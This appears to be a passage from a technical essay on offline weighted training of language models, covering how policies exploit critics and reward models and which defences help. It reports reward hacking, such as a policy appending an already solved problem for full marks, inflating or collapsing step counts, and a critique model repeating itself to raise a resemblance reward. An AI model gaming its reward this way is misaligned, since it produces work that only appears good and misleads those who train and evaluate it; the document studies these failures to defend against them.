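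Ordinary tests had done little to predict this. Rewording existing solutions usually changed either model's score by less than 0.1. Inserting a false assumption lowered the score from Qwen's model by 0.78 on average and the score from Skywork's by only 0.15, so Qwen's model looked safer. A search for meaningless words that would raise the score also failed on Qwen's model, while 100 such words raised the smaller Skywork model's average score on new problems from 0.305 to 0.924. Yet training against Qwen's model went wrong faster. A critic that does well on held-out chats from the support log could likewise fail once a policy is optimised against it.

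In *ScalePRM* (2025), a policy that failed a problem added a different, already solved problem to its answer, and the reward model gave the whole response full marks. When the average step score counted for 40 per cent of the reward, the policy wrote more and more steps. Under another reward, which had no penalty tied to the number of steps, it reduced its solutions to a single step.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to write critiques and rewarded both for reaching the right verdict and for resembling human critiques. Late in training, it repeated identical critiques, which raised the resemblance reward while the verdict reward fell. In response, the researchers told the model that measured resemblance to check for repetition first.

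All these policies could generate new text during training and receive scores for it. A policy trained only on a log cannot search this way, so the results do not show how often it would exploit its critic. The results are more relevant to decoding, where a fixed critic also scores new text and no new reward corrects the critic.

None of these studies directly measures critic exploitation in value-weighted offline training. A direct test would be to train a critic on a fixed log, extract policies at several values of η, and compare the critic's predictions for the policies' replies with the rewards and independent judgements those replies receive. The Reddit experiments are close to this test, but they don't report the critic's predictions or real votes on the new replies.

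### Habits that accompany success

Weighted training can strengthen useless or harmful behaviour even when there is no critic to exploit. In *HARNESSMDP*, Yi and Song (2026) trained a controller that selects a language-model agent's next action, such as looking something up, writing a draft, checking its work or submitting an answer. The language model stays unchanged.

The controller learns from recorded runs. Each run's advantage is its score minus the average score for the same task, and every decision in the run gets the weight w = exp(advantage/η). Yi and Song prove that, under ideal reweighting, the average of any measurable behaviour Ψ changes by

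ΔΨ = Cov(w, Ψ) / average of w

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the behaviour is more common in runs with high weights. The formula does not ask whether the behaviour caused the success.

Suppose half the chats in the support log have weight 2 and the other half have weight 0.5. Long apologies occur in 60 per cent of the first half and 40 per cent of the second, perhaps because the most skilled expert is also the most polite. The covariance between weight and long apologies is 0.075 and the average weight is 1.25, so weighting raises the share of chats with long apologies from 50 to 56 per cent, even if the apologies help nobody.

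Yi and Song gave no reward for checking because, as they show, a bonus for particular actions can change which policy is best. The controller learned to check anyway. Across six kinds of task, the number of runs with a check before submission rose from 1 to 113 out of 1,080. But on research questions, premature submissions rose by 25 percentage points, more than the 13.9-point rise in checking, and accuracy fell by 0.3 points.

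The weights may not be the only cause of the early submissions. Yi and Song compared the learned controller with the original one, but the log also contained exploratory runs, and imitating those runs even without the weights could have introduced some of the early submissions. The number of runs counted as premature also depends heavily on the threshold. None of the original controller's research runs counted as premature at one threshold, and all of them did at a slightly higher one.

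As in the Reddit experiment, the same scoring procedure produced the training rewards and the final grades. Accuracy on programming tasks rose from 71.2 to 81.2 per cent, but the grader for those tasks gave some credit for testing and checking. However, forcing the agent to check before every submission did not change the score, so extra checks alone do not explain the gain.

### How much the defences help

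Two critics help when their errors are independent. In the earlier example with errors of 0.05, training V on the lower of two independent estimates would change its average error from +0.01 to −0.0175 per token, so V would underestimate values instead of overestimating them. If both critics made identical errors, the average error would stay at +0.01. ILQL's two heads share a transformer, so their errors are probably partly correlated. Both heads also learn from the same rewards, so adding more critics would not correct errors in those rewards.

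Conservatism, ILQL's penalty on unrecorded tokens, addresses the main weakness of decoding. It does not protect against an overrated token in the log, because it raises the values of recorded tokens. Q-SFT's upper bound, where it holds, keeps the learned values below the true ones, as Hong and colleagues intended, but those true values are defined by the recorded reward, including its errors.

Capping the weights at 20 cuts the probability of the overrated token in the table from 35.5 to 16.8 per cent. The cap helps much less over ten such positions, where the model still chooses at least one overrated token in 84 per cent of replies. Raising η to 1 works far better, but the model then learns less from tokens that really are good.

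A limit on KL divergence restrains good and bad changes alike. Raising one token's probability from 1 to 35.5 per cent adds about 1 nat of divergence (the unit for natural logarithms). Averaged over a 100-token reply, that is 0.01 nats per token, so a policy can have a low average divergence from the data and still make a serious mistake at the one point where the critic is wrong. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a KL penalty raised the score from the training reward model at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the score from the gold reward model.

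An independent judge can reveal errors in both the critic and the reward. The larger reward model in A-LoL's test served this purpose, but a judge trained on similar data may make similar errors. Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining reward models with different strengths, and training a test policy against them before relying on them. For the support company, the best judges would be customers who report a week later whether the repair worked. The company should keep these reports out of training, because a judge that supplies rewards is no longer independent.

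Weighted training allows a further check that decoding does not, because the weights exist before training starts. The company can sort its chats by weight and read the ones that will influence the model most. This is easier when the weights are large, since a small part of the log may then have most of the influence. The company can also use Yi and Song's formula to estimate how much training would increase reply length, apologies or premature claims of success. With decoding, the company has nothing comparable to read until the model has written its replies.
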